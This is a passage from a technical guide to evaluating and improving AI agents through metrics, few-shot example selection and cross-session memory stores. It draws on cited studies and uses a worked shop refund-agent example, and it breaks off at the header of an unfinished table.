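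An average success rate also doesn't show how consistent an agent is. The measure pass^k counts a task only if all k trials succeed. The estimate for a task is the share of all possible groups of k trials, drawn from those run, that contain no failure. If an agent fails a task once and then passes it three times, the estimate is 3/4 for k = 1, 1/2 for k = 2, 1/4 for k = 3 and zero for k = 4. For k = 2, for example, three of the six possible pairs contain no failure. Tablan and colleagues point out that pass^4 gives no credit to an agent that learned from its first failure and never failed again.

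Hold rate is the chance that an agent that passed a task in one trial passes it again in the next. In the same example, two passes, in the second and third trials, are followed by another trial. The agent passes again both times, so the hold rate is 2/2, or 1.

A hold rate is evidence of retention only to the extent that it exceeds the rate without memory. An agent without memory can also have a high hold rate, because the tasks it passes are mostly easy ones that it is likely to pass again. Suppose it passes one task 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. Its average success rate is 50%, but its expected hold rate is (0.9² + 0.1²)/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.82. Tablan and colleagues measured hold rates of 0.61 and 0.70 for their two models without memory.

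When an agent learns several things in turn, each lesson can affect the others. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tests every task after every stage of learning. The invented scores below are for a shop agent that receives lessons on refunds, then deliveries, then invoices.

| Time of test | Refunds | Deliveries | Invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any lessons | 40 | 30 | 50 |
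| After refund lessons | 60 | 32 | 50 |
| After delivery lessons | 48 | 62 | 51 |
| After invoice lessons | 45 | 40 | 66 |

Backward transfer is the average change in a task's score from the end of its own stage to the end of all stages, excluding the last task. Here it is [(45 − 60) + (40 − 62)]/2 = −18.5 points. Forward transfer is the average change from a task's original score to its score just before its own stage, excluding the first task. Here it is [(32 − 30) + (51 − 50)]/2 = +1.5 points.

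The agent still handles refunds and deliveries better than it did at the start, but it has lost most of that improvement. If the model is frozen, later notes may have replaced the earlier ones, contradicted them or made them harder to retrieve.

### How false successes show

A gain that disappears on new tasks suggests that answers have leaked into the text, so Dong and colleagues require a skill to serve a class of problems and forbid it from containing the output of a test task. Task descriptions can also leak the marking criteria. Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale*, had AI agents generate about 1,000 test tasks from 500 skills and discard any with this flaw. The shop's developer can set aside some claims with different dates, products and wording, and test the skill on them once it is finished.

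If scores rise steadily from one trial to the next with memory turned off, something is passing between runs, because later trials should then beat the first only by chance. With memory on, a rise is expected, but the agent may only be storing answers to the test. Tablan and colleagues argue against that explanation because their simulated customers varied between trials and a second model also benefited from the stored rules. Improvement on unfamiliar types of task would be stronger evidence, but they did not test for it.

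A change in output format can look like a change in ability. Suppose the agent decides every claim correctly but writes "declined" where the checking program expects "refused". A skill that supplies the expected word will raise its score on those claims from 0% to 100% without changing any decision. An agent can also lose marks because its format has drifted, even though it can still do the task. Specifying the required format in both conditions removes this difference, and scoring format separately from decisions shows any remaining effect.

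Shaposhnikov and colleagues, who work for the skills company Tessl, similarly score task completion separately from following the skill's instructions. In one task, the instruction-following criteria require a particular command for checking the user's identity. An agent without the skill might complete the task another way and lose those points, so a gain on these criteria alone shows that the agent's method has changed.

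They use a language model as the judge, and such a judge may give a reply higher marks because it is longer, more polished or closer to the skill's wording. Their judge is also given the agent's logs, which may reveal whether the agent had the skill. If the judge's marks rise but the number of correct refunds does not, style is a likely explanation. The developer can check this by giving the judge the same decision written in two styles, without indicating which condition produced it.

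When a program can check the result, the measurement doesn't depend on the judge's preferences. Tablan and colleagues' test compares the bank's final database with the correct one, and the shop could do the same with its refund records. Such a check can still miss mistakes in how the agent reached the result. Zhang notes that in τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark that the bank test comes from, an agent can reach the right outcome without asking for a confirmation that the policy requires.

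## Choosing examples for the prompt

A developer who is considering adding examples to an agent's prompt has to decide whether she needs any. If she does, she has to choose which to use, how many, in what order and format, and whether to use the same ones for every query. Published experiments can suggest what to try first, but their results differ so much between models and tasks that she will still need to test the agent on her own claims with and without the examples.

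### Examples or an instruction

An instruction can state a rule such as the 30-day limit exactly, whereas a few examples may leave it unclear. Examples are better for things that are hard to describe, such as how warmly to decline a claim. They also show the exact form an answer should take, and in mathematics this seems to explain much of their apparent benefit.

Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested open models on two sets of mathematics problems, the school-level GSM8K and the harder MATH. Their examples included worked reasoning, and every prompt included instructions to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box. Common scoring programs for GSM8K used the last number in the reply instead of the boxed one. Examples raised the results under that scoring, but the prompt without examples did best when the researchers scored the boxed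 number. The examples' content also seemed to have little effect on strong models. The largest model, with 72 billion weights, did about as well when half the tokens in the examples were replaced by "XXX".

Examples did help weaker models. With the corrected scoring, eight examples clearly raised the accuracy of a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion weights and two older models with 7 billion. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern for reasoning about generalisations that allow exceptions, such as "birds fly". Claude 3 Haiku gained about 25% from examples, while most strong models hardly changed and Claude 3 Opus lost about 7%.

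The evidence is mixed for reasoning models, which are trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. DeepSeek's researchers warned in 2025 that examples might impair such models. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, using five small models derived from DeepSeek's R1. On a set of competition problems, five worked examples raised the 32-billion-weight model's score from 10.0% to 43.3% but lowered the 8-billion-weight model's from 36.7% to 23.3%. A single example worked better than several. The low starting scores may be misleading, because many replies to the problem alone contained fewer than 30 tokens of reasoning. On MATH, adding only "Let's think step by step" raised the larger model's score from 42.3% to 75.6%, close to the 79.0% it reached with examples. Much of the gain from examples may therefore have come from getting the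 model to reason at all.

*Absurd World* (2026) found that adding examples could lower accuracy on puzzles set in altered versions of the real world. A later version of R1 solved every puzzle without examples, but only 88% to 98% with them, depending on the rules.

Examples helped more when the task was unfamiliar. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) placed a different fruit on each square of a hidden grid. The model read the fruits along a random walk through the grid and saw a few pairs of fruits two squares apart. It then had to name the fruit two squares to the right of a given fruit. Adding up to 32 solved grids, each with the fruits in different places, improved the predictions of nine models, though the gains shrank as the number grew. The models' activations encoded the grid's layout equally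 well without the solved grids, but the models' answers depended less on that layout. Matsutani and colleagues concede that shortcuts, such as eliminating candidates, explain part of the gain.

They also report gains on web tasks, the board game Othello and the ARC-AGI visual puzzles. Their models rarely solved a whole ARC-AGI puzzle, so they counted correct cells instead. By that measure, copying the input grid would score 51% on the first version of the test.

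Examples therefore don't always hurt reasoning models. The shop's developer can start with the instruction alone and add examples if the agent misunderstands the task or gets the form of the reply wrong.

### Similar or varied examples

Suppose the shop has 500 past claims with correct replies. A program can turn each claim into a vector and select those closest to the new one, on the theory that similar claims need similar replies. But it may pick five that are nearly identical to each other. Selecting for diversity covers more kinds of claim, but some of them may have little to do with the customer's problem.

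Maximal marginal relevance is a way to combine the two. The program picks examples one at a time, each time taking the candidate x with the highest value of

λ · similarity(x, query) − (1 − λ) · greatest similarity of x to an example already chosen

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight on similarity to the query. With λ at 0.5, a candidate with a similarity of 0.9 to the query and 0.95 to an earlier pick scores −0.025. One with similarities of 0.7 and 0.3 scores 0.2, so the program chooses it although it is further from the query.

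Such methods often make little difference. Cheng and colleagues compared seven methods, including random choice, similarity, diversity and this combination. With eight examples, most did no better on strong models than a prompt with no examples. *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024) found no significant advantage over random selection across 18 datasets when the context could hold many examples.

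Choosing the examples most similar to the question can even lower a model's score. In *Training-Free Long-Context Scaling of Large Language Models* (2024), a model with 7 billion weights scored 33.9 on a reading test when given the most similar examples, 35.6 with random ones and 35.9 with the least similar. The differences are small, but the order was the same on a second question-answering test. The model may have scored lower because it copied answers from examples that closely resembled the question.

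### A worked set for the refund agent

These averages do not mean that any four examples will do. Suppose the developer takes the following claims from the shop's records:

| Days since delivery | Customer's message | Agent's reply |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Short: the kettle leaks, refund please | Refund |
| 12 | Short: wrong colour, refund please | Refund |
| 45 | Long: a birthday, a house move and a flickering lamp | Decline, offer repair |
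| 63 | Long: two earlier phone calls and a faulty toaster | Decline, offer repair |

Every reply is correct, but both refused claims are long messages, since customers who claim late often explain why. The examples are therefore equally consistent with the shop's rule and with a rule that refunds short messages and declines long ones. They also fit any time limit from 12 to 44 days.

She repairs the set by giving each decision one short and one long message, and by choosing claims on either side of the limit:

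| Days since delivery | Customer's message | Agent's reply |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Short | Refund |
| 30 | Long | Refund |
| 31 | Short | Decline, offer repair |
| 63 | Long | Decline, offer repair |

The claims on days 30 and 31 contradict the length rule. The odds formula used earlier roughly estimates how much they help. Suppose that, whichever rule is correct, each example has a 95% chance of matching it. Each contradicting example then multiplies the odds in favour of the date rule by 0.95/0.05 = 19, and the two together multiply them by 361. The other two examples leave the odds unchanged, as all four did in the original set. A real model would probably shift less, since later examples tend to add less than earlier ones.

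Test claims should also make the two rules disagree:

| Test claim | Date rule | Length rule |
|---|---|---|
| Day 8, long message | Refund | Decline |
| Day 52, short message | Decline | Refund |
| Day 8, short message | Refund | Refund |
| Day 52, long message | Decline | Decline |

An agent that followed the length rule would score 50% on these four claims and 0% on the first two. If every test claim resembled the original examples, it would score 100%. The developer should run each claim several times with the original set, the repaired set and no examples, and report the first two claims separately. If the model already tends to base refunds on dates, the original set may only make it decline long, valid claims somewhat more often. Further claims on days 25 and 35 would test whether the agent applies the time limit.

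Four examples cannot rule out every coincidence. If both refused customers were rude, tone would also predict the decision. Covering every combination of decision, length, tone and product type, with two values each, would take 2⁴ = 16 examples. Putting the date rule in the instruction and testing for the other patterns takes less work.

### How many examples

Agarwal and colleagues (2024) found substantial gains from many-shot prompting, which uses hundreds or thousands of examples. *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026) notes that the largest set in their study did not always give the best result. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) reports that performance kept rising with thousands of examples on many tasks with a large number of possible labels. For example, a shop that sorts messages into 100 categories needs 300 examples to show three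 of each.

Later work found clearer limits. Ou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdapShot*, report these accuracies for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights:

| Task | No examples | 8 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI: does a sentence answer a question? | 20.3% | 54.1% | 78.0% | 76.8% | 66.7% |
| CoLA: is a sentence acceptable English? | 16.9% | 48.4% | 48.8% | 54.2% | 55.0% |
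| GSM8K: school mathematics | 45.6% | 30.5% | 45.0% | 58.1% | Out of memory |
| MathQA: mathematics questions | 1.2% | 35.0% | 48.3% | 23.2% | Out of memory |

QNLI and CoLA each have two possible answers, so guessing would be right about half the time. The scores of 20.3% and 16.9% without examples suggest that many replies were in the wrong form, and that the first eight examples mostly fixed this. This doesn't explain why the MathQA score fell between 256 and 512 examples. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) also found that performance rose, peaked and then declined, dropping sharply beyond 900 examples.

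Where the decline begins depends on the task. Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024) tested 12 long-context models in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*. When a model could answer from the few examples most like the query, the best models did well with up to 64,000 tokens of examples. When it had to combine information from all the examples, many models did much worse at only 16,000 tokens. A model with a million-token window therefore can't be assumed to learn equally well from a million tokens of examples.

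Long prompts also need more computation, because doubling a prompt's length roughly quadruples the work of the attention heads. Ou and colleagues reduce this work by storing the results of processing each example and by choosing the number of examples separately for each query. Their program adds examples in order of relevance and tests whether the model is confident enough to answer. It calculates the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" and stops when their entropy, a measure of uncertainty, is low.

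On QNLI, the method raised Qwen's accuracy to 82.5%, above the best result in the table for a fixed number of examples. With a smaller Llama model it reached only 51.2%, compared with 57.9% for a fixed set of 512 examples. The stopping rule has a weakness, because entropy is also low when the model is almost certain the answer is "No". The program also selects relevant examples for each query, so the gain on QNLI does not come from the number of examples alone.

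The refund agent has only two main decisions to learn. Its developer can test prompts with 2, 4, 8 and 16 examples on claims she has set aside, and stop adding examples when the score levels off.

### Order and format

In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of example order and example choice on accuracy. For each task they made ten sets of examples, put each set in ten orders and tested every version on 500 items. They calculated the standard deviation of accuracy across orders of the same set, and across sets in the same order. The deviation averaged 1.97 percentage points for order and 2.25 for choice over 14 open models and GPT-5 nano. GPT-5 nano was slightly more sensitive to order than to choice.

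They also tested 128 random orders on separate development items. For classification, trying 16 to 32 orders was enough to find one with more than 98% of the best order's accuracy, and about 250 development items were enough. But a good order for GSM8K was no better than average on MATH. The best order also depends on the model, according to *OptiSeq* (2025), so the developer should repeat the search if she changes models. With four examples, she can test all 24 possible orders.

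A model may favour the answer that occurs most often in the examples, or the one that occurs last. Zhao and colleagues described both biases in GPT-3 in 2021. If three of the shop's four examples are refusals, or if the last two are, the agent may decline valid claims more often. The developer can check for this by replacing the customer's message and delivery record with "N/A" and seeing which decision the model still prefers. Balancing the decisions in the examples and alternating them reduces the risk. Bertsch and colleagues found that grouping examples with the same label lowered performance, although long sets were less sensitive to random shuffling than short ones.

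The examples should have the same layout as the real task and use the exact words the checking program accepts. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), examples with random labels from the correct set did 5 to 16 percentage points better than examples with random English words as labels, in models that had to produce the label themselves. The examples should also include the same kinds of input as the real task. If the real agent sees a delivery record but the examples show only the customer's message, they omit the date that explains each decision, and the model is more likely to use message length as a cue.

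### Fixed or retrieved for each query

A fixed set of examples is easier to test because the same text comes before every customer's claim, and the harness can store the results of processing that text. Retrieval makes more sense when there are more possible answers than examples that fit in the prompt. *In-Context Learning for Text Classification with Many Labels* (2023) used retrieval to supply examples of only the most relevant labels for each query. Bertsch and colleagues found that retrieval worked very well with short contexts but added less as the number of examples grew.

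For the refund agent, retrieval could bring back the bias towards the most frequent answer. For a claim made on day 29, it might return four refused claims from days 30 to 36, and the agent might then refuse a valid claim. Retrieving the two closest refunds and the two closest refusals would prevent this imbalance. Because the agent has only two main decisions to choose between, a fixed set of examples is simpler.

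### Several tasks in one context

A long session may contain refund examples, then delivery and invoice work, then another refund claim. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning can Perform Continual Learning Like Humans*, studied how well models retain one task while others fill the context. Their tasks were random Markov chains, sequences in which the probability of each symbol depends only on the symbol before it. The model could not have learned these probabilities in training, so it had to infer them from the context.

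The researchers gave the model either one block of 100 observations from the target chain, one block of 500, or five blocks of 100 separated by gaps of 10 to 600 observations from other chains. The model then read up to 700 observations from another chain and predicted the target chain again. A score of 1 meant its predictions matched the true probabilities, and 0 meant it had retained nothing. The researchers repeated each experiment 16 times.

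After a single block of practice or 500 observations in a row, performance fell sharply as soon as another chain began. Spaced practice preserved performance much better. With eight-symbol chains and gaps of 200 observations, Llama 3 8B scored 0.78 immediately after practice and 0.79 after 600 observations of another chain. Gaps of 100 to 400 observations worked best. Labelling each block with its task improved retention under every schedule, most of all with spaced practice.

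The drop occurs even though a transformer can still read the earlier blocks. *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning*, a theoretical paper from 2026, shows for simplified forms of attention that a model mixes information from different tasks, which can bias its predictions. Spaced practice also switches back and forth between tasks several times, which may help the model learn what the labels mean. Kang and colleagues' experiment does not separate that effect from the effect of the spacing itself.

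The comparison with humans in the paper's title is weak. The researchers fitted a model of human memory to each system's results, and by their own measure even the closest system was about 16 standard deviations from the human average. The models were also small, and the paper calls one of them DeepSeek-R1 while its reference list names a DeepSeek coding model with 7 billion weights. The shop could reasonably test labelling examples by task and repeating the refund examples after a long stretch of other work, but we can infer little about the best gap for customer messages from the best gap for Markov chains.

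### Signs that the examples have failed

The agent may copy details from the examples into replies where they don't belong. It might offer to repair a kettle when the customer bought a lamp, or apologise for a delay that never happened. Details such as message length can also affect its decisions. To check for this, the developer can change the products, names and message lengths in the examples, keep the decisions correct, and run the same test claims again. If the agent's decisions change, it is relying on those details.

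The agent may also be right only on claims similar to the examples. An average score can hide this, so the developer should report scores for familiar and unfamiliar claims separately. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that, with artificial languages, learning from examples carried over only to languages close to the one shown.

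If a gain in accuracy disappears when the examples are shuffled, it probably came from a lucky order. The prompt writer should test several orders and compare their average accuracy with the accuracy without examples. If one order raises accuracy by 8 points and five others leave it unchanged, the average gain is only 1.3 points, and the writer should test the best order on new inputs before relying on it.

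## Building a memory that carries lessons between sessions

A developer picked the examples in the refund agent's prompt, or wrote the rule for retrieving them. A memory store can instead collect lessons from the agent's own work. The agent handles a claim, learns the outcome and writes a note, and in a later session it reads the note before handling a similar claim. Bad choices in these steps can make the agent perform worse than it would with no memory.

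### One pass through the loop

Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues (2025), in *Evo-Memory*, compare more than ten kinds of agent memory. They describe the loop that all of them share with equations like these:

Rₜ = R(Mₜ, xₜ)

ŷₜ = F(C(xₜ, Rₜ))

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, h(xₜ, ŷₜ, fₜ))

Here xₜ is the current task and Mₜ is the store before the task. R selects the relevant entries, C combines them with the task to form the context, and the frozen model F produces the output ŷₜ. The agent then receives feedback fₜ. The function h turns the episode and its feedback into a new entry, and U adds that entry to the store.

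In the refund case, the supervisor's correction is fₜ and the agent's rule about late claims is the new entry. Saving the rule does not change the function F.

### What each method added

According to Tablan and colleagues, Reflexion (2023) showed that an agent could improve within a task by giving itself feedback in words. Voyager (2023), with its library of reusable code, kept what it learned for later tasks. ExpeL (2023) extracted reusable lessons during a separate training phase. Agent Workflow Memory (2024) stored workflows, or routines drawn from successful attempts.

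*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from failures as well as successes, without using correct answers. After each task, the agent's own model judges whether the attempt succeeded and writes up to three lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a short text. The model is instructed to write lessons that would apply beyond the particular website or request.

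In one of the paper's examples, an agent had to find the date of a customer's first purchase. Without memory, the agent looked only at the table of recent orders and gave the date of the latest one. With lessons from earlier tasks in its context, it opened the full order history and found the right date.

*Memento* (2025) treats memory as a bank of past cases. One part of the agent plans the work and another carries it out. Because good and bad choices of cases both affect later results, the paper models the process as a series of decisions that depend on the current state of the memory. Its tests favoured a small, curated bank.

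*Evo-Memory* turned ten existing datasets into streams of tasks, with the agent updating its memory after each one. Wei and colleagues also added two methods of their own. ExpRAG retrieves records of similar past tasks and shows them to the model as examples. ReMem lets the agent choose at each step whether to think, act or refine its memory, for instance by discarding a retrieved record that doesn't help. These are average success rates on four sets of interactive tasks, covering household chores, navigation, planning and science experiments:

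| Model | No memory of earlier tasks | Agent Workflow Memory | ExpRAG | ReMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32% | 30% | 46% | 50% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 57% | 49% | 63% | 78% |

ExpRAG did well considering how simple it is. ReMem did even better, but it also gives the agent extra rounds of reasoning before each action, so some of its lead may not come from memory. The gains were smaller on datasets of single questions, where Claude's average rose from 54% to 59% with ExpRAG and 58% with ReMem.

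ReMem helped most on datasets whose tasks resembled one another. The correlation between task similarity and improvement was 0.72 for Gemini and 0.56 for Claude. These figures are imprecise because there were so few datasets, but a positive correlation makes sense, since a lesson can only help if it applies to a later task.

### Which feedback to trust

Feedback can come from a program that checks the result, a person who reviews it, or a language model acting as a judge. The shop should be careful with customer ratings. A customer who gets a refund on day 45 will probably rate the agent highly, and an agent that learned from ratings would soon have notes recommending late refunds. Checking refund records against delivery dates would avoid this.

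Many tasks have no such record, so ReasoningBank relies on a model to judge whether each attempt succeeded. On 187 shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 72.7% of attempts correctly, so more than a quarter of the lessons came from attempts with the wrong label. When Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges of different accuracy, the agent did about equally well with judges that were right 70% to 90% of the time, and best with a perfect judge. Moderate errors may have done little damage because some advice, such as checking every page of a list, is sound even if the attempt was misjudged. Such errors would do more damage to a lesson about when to give a refund.

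The agent can learn more from a task by attempting it several times and comparing the attempts. Ouyang and colleagues had an agent make five attempts at each shopping task and then pick the best. It succeeded on 42.2% of tasks without memory, 52.4% when it drew lessons from each attempt separately, and 55.1% when it drew them from comparing the attempts. The difference between the last two results is about five tasks out of 187, so it could be chance.

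### What to store, and when

A raw record keeps every detail of an episode but takes up a lot of context. A fact, such as where to find a delivery date, is short and easy to check. A rule tells the agent what to do but can leave out exceptions. For example, "Offer a repair after day 30" omits the shop's instruction to pass injury cases to a colleague.

Ouyang and colleagues compared three kinds of entry on WebArena, a set of tasks on test copies of websites. Synapse stores past attempts, Agent Workflow Memory stores workflows, and ReasoningBank stores lessons. All three used the same retrieval and the same way of adding entries. These are success rates over 684 tasks:

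| Model | No memory | Synapse | Agent Workflow Memory | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 42.1% | 44.1% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 47.7% | 47.6% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 42.6% | 40.8% | 46.3% |

ReasoningBank also reduced the average number of steps from 9.7 to 8.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Judging attempts and writing lessons used extra tokens, but shorter attempts saved some, so total use per task rose by only 4.3%. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, ReasoningBank raised the success rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 34.2% to 38.8% and that of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 54.0% to 57.4%.

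The paper also claims that the lessons transfer better to tasks spanning several websites. WebArena has only 29 of these. With memory, the number solved rose from three to four for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from two to four for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from none to one for Claude. These numbers are too small to support much of a conclusion.

Failures are harder to use than successes. On the shopping tasks, ReasoningBank scored 46.5% with lessons from successes alone and 49.7% when it also stored lessons from failures, a difference of six tasks. Adding failures to Agent Workflow Memory lowered its score from 44.4% to 42.2%. Wei and colleagues found a much larger drop for ExpRAG, which stores the episodes themselves. When they added failed episodes to the store, its success on household tasks fell from 59% to 25% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but rose slightly with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 74% to 76%. A failed episode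 in the context can act as an example of what to do, even if it is labelled as a failure, and some models may be better than others at using the label. For the refund agent, a short note explaining the mistake is safer than a transcript of a wrongful refund.

ReasoningBank writes its lessons after a task ends. An agent that writes a note during a task can use it immediately, but it isn't yet clear whether the agent's approach will work. The agent may still need to write the note then if compaction is about to remove the details. The shop could let the agent keep temporary notes during a conversation and save lasting rules only after checking the refund record.

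### Getting the right lesson back into the context

A store needs an index, which determines what the search compares. ReasoningBank turns each past request into a vector and compares it with the new request's vector. This works when similar requests need similar handling. In the refund case, though, "I'd like my money back for this kettle" could arrive on day 12 or day 45, so the request alone doesn't show which rule applies. The index should include the delivery date or the situation in which the rule is useful.

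In *MemCollab*, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a model classify each mathematics or programming problem, then searched only the lessons from problems of the same type. This worked better than searching the whole store by similarity. They found that different branches of mathematics tend to produce different errors, so a lesson from a probability problem is less likely to help with algebra.

Either the harness or the agent can start the search. ReasoningBank's harness puts the retrieved lessons in the system prompt before the agent begins, along with an instruction to discuss at each step whether to use them. The lessons always reach the context, but the harness chooses them using only the opening request. An agent that runs its own searches can search again when a customer mentions something new, though it may fail to search at all. The shop could have the harness insert a few rules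 that apply to nearly every claim and let the agent search for other lessons.

Coding agents that keep notes for themselves often load some of them automatically and leave the model to open the rest. Claude Code, for example, loads part of its notes index at the start of a session. Suppose the agent discovers that a project's tests fail unless a database is running. Once the tests have passed with the database running, the agent can save the command that starts it in a detailed note and add a line about it to the index. If the agent saves the note before then, it records only what it expected to work. The next session will begin with the index line in context if the line falls within the loading limit. The model has to open the file to see any lines past that limit, so the most widely useful notes should come first.

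Loading more memories doesn't always help. On the shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 39.0% without memory and 49.7% with lessons from the single most similar past task. With lessons from two, three and four past tasks, the score fell to 46.0%, 45.5% and 44.4%. Chang and colleagues also found that results improved and then declined as they loaded more memories, but their best setting was three. The units differ, since one past task can supply several lessons in both systems, so neither number is a general rule. The developer can start with one past case and test whether a second helps.

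### A bank agent that learns between attempts

In an experiment published in July 2026, Tablan and colleagues tested the whole loop on customer-service tasks for a bank. The agent can read and change the bank's database, but it has to search about 700 linked documents for the bank's policies, which aren't in its prompt. In earlier published tests, the best models completed only about 40% of the tasks, even with the relevant documents already in the prompt.

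The control agent could search all 700 documents but kept nothing between its four trials of each of the 97 tasks, so any gain from memory was in addition to the gain from document search. The other two agents began with an empty memory store. After each conversation, one was told only whether the final database was correct, while the other was also given the correct sequence of actions if it had failed.

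All writing waited until the conversation was over. If an agent tried to save a rule earlier, the harness acknowledged the request but stored nothing, so that a confident mistake would not enter the store. Once the verdict arrived, the same agent reviewed the conversation and wrote a rule with two parts. A refund version might look like this:

WHEN a customer asks for a refund more than 30 days after delivery and reports no injury, THEN decline the refund and open a repair order.

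The WHEN part must name the customer's goal and something the agent can observe that separates this situation from similar ones. The THEN part gives the exact action, including any product names, amounts or reasons that affect the result. After a success, the harness listed the actions that had changed something, because the last action in a conversation is often a goodbye or a transfer. After a failure with a correction, it showed the agent how its actions had differed from the correct ones. If a rule left out an essential value, the harness rejected it and showed the agent what was missing.

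When two similar situations require different actions, the agent could combine their rules into one rule with a branch for each situation. Each branch would need a condition the agent can observe and an action already known to be correct.

An agent that knew only that it had failed could record what to avoid, but not what to do instead. Suppose it offered a customer the wrong one of five bank cards. Knowing that it failed would rule out that card but not show which of the other four was right. The instructions therefore told the agent to record what to avoid and not to guess the answer. Even the warning can be wrong, because the agent learns only that the conversation as a whole failed. If it chose the right card but entered the wrong address, it might warn against the card.

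To use its memory, the agent had to run a search. A reminder with the customer's first message told it to search before responding, to search again if the situation changed, and to reread any verified rule before taking an important action. Each entry included a question that a future agent might ask, which served as the main hook for the search. The results were:

| Model and feedback | Success rate | Tasks solved at least once | Hold rate |
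|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, no memory | 0.064 | 13 of 97 | 0.61 |
| Mistral Large, verdicts | 0.103 | 16 of 97 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Large, verdicts and corrections | 0.170 | 32 of 97 | 0.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no memory | 0.248 | 40 of 97 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, verdicts and corrections | 0.397 | 62 of 97 | 0.83 |

Learning from verdicts raised the success rate of Mistral Large, an open-weight model, to 1.6 times the baseline, and adding corrections raised it to 2.6 times. The 95% interval for the gain was 0.8 to 7.2 percentage points with verdicts alone, so that effect could be small, and 5.7 to 15.7 points with corrections. Claude Sonnet 5 gained 14.9 points from corrections. The researchers didn't test it with verdicts alone because of the cost.

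The control, which had no memory, failed all four trials on 84 tasks. With corrections, Mistral Large solved 22 of those tasks at least once, 19 of them only after failing the first trial, as one would expect if it had learned from the correction. With verdicts alone, it solved five. Some of these successes could be luck, since four failures don't prove that an agent can't solve a task. The control itself solved five tasks in one of the last two trials after failing them in both of the first two. The five tasks solved with verdicts alone are therefore weak evidence of learning, but luck is unlikely to explain all 22 solved with corrections.

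The agent learning from verdicts passed again on the next trial after 23 of its 26 passes, a hold rate of 0.88. The control's rate was 0.61, but both rates come from so few passes that their uncertainty ranges overlap. With corrections, the rate was 0.65. Corrections led the agent to solve harder tasks, on which it may have been less reliable even with the right rule, so the lower rate doesn't show that corrected rules are easier to forget.

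### Learning a rule or recalling an answer

The researchers work for the company that sells the memory system, and they ran each condition only once. They released their data and every trial's results, so others can check the counts. The feedback in the experiment also contained no errors. In a real bank, a customer might confirm a solution that later proves wrong, or a reviewer might not see the case for a week. *ReasoningBank*'s tests with simulated judges suggest that an agent can tolerate some bad verdicts, but the bank agent copied its corrections almost word for word, so a wrong correction would put a wrong action into a rule labelled as verified.

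More importantly, it is unclear how much the agent learned beyond the answers to these 97 tasks. When an agent that received corrections failed a task, it wrote the correct actions into a rule and later retried the same task. It still had to recognise the situation, but it didn't have to work out the answer.

The first trials partly test whether the rules help with new tasks, because the store already held rules from most of the other tasks when the agents first tried the last ones. If those rules had helped much, the agents with memory should have beaten the control on the first trial. Mistral Large solved six tasks without memory, five with verdicts and nine with corrections. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 22 without memory and 26 with corrections. Tablan and colleagues consider these differences too small to distinguish from chance. They attribute this to each task depending on its own policy,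 which would leave few lessons to share. The rules also helped a second model, but on the same 97 tasks. The gains are therefore mainly evidence that an agent can recognise a recurring situation and apply a stored answer.

Recall can still be valuable, because many customers ask for the same few things and a shop that corrects a mistake once wants the agent to get it right next time. But even recall was far from reliable here. By the fourth trial, Mistral Large had received the correct actions after each of its failures, yet it completed only 23 of the 97 tasks. We can't tell from the success rate whether it failed to find the rule or found it and failed to follow it. A log of its searches and the rules they returned would help distinguish these failures.

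The shop's developer can measure recall and generalisation separately. She lets the agent learn from one set of claims and then stops it from writing to the store. One group of test claims repeats the old cases in new words, and another applies the same policies to new products and dates. A third group involves policies the agent has had no lessons about. She runs all three groups with and without the store. If only the first group's scores improve with the store, the agent has mostly stored answers. If the third group's scores fall, that would suggest the agent is applying its rules where they don't belong.

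### Using another model's memories

A team that replaces its model may want to keep the memory store. To test whether one model can use another's store, Tablan and colleagues gave Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5 read-only access to the rules that the other had written with corrections. Mistral Large's success rate rose from its baseline of 0.064 to 0.289, and Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 0.248 to 0.314.

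With Claude's rules, Mistral Large's success rate was about 12 points higher than its average of 0.170 in its own learning run. That average includes the first trial, when its store had only just begun to fill. By the fourth trial its success rate with its own rules was 0.237, which makes the difference about 5 points in a fairer comparison. Claude did much worse with Mistral Large's rules than with its own, which had brought it to 48 of 97 tasks by the fourth trial. Both stores drew on the same corrections, so Claude may have written clearer rules.

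Chang and colleagues found that giving a model memories made from another model's work can hurt its performance. They had Qwen2.5-32B, which has 32 billion weights, solve mathematics and programming problems, and turned its solutions into guidance for two smaller models. The table gives average accuracy over four benchmarks. In "Own attempts compared", the lessons came from comparing two solutions that the model sampled for each practice problem. MemCollab's lessons came from comparing solutions by two different models.

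| Model | No memory | Own memories | Memories from the 32B model | Own attempts compared | MemCollab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
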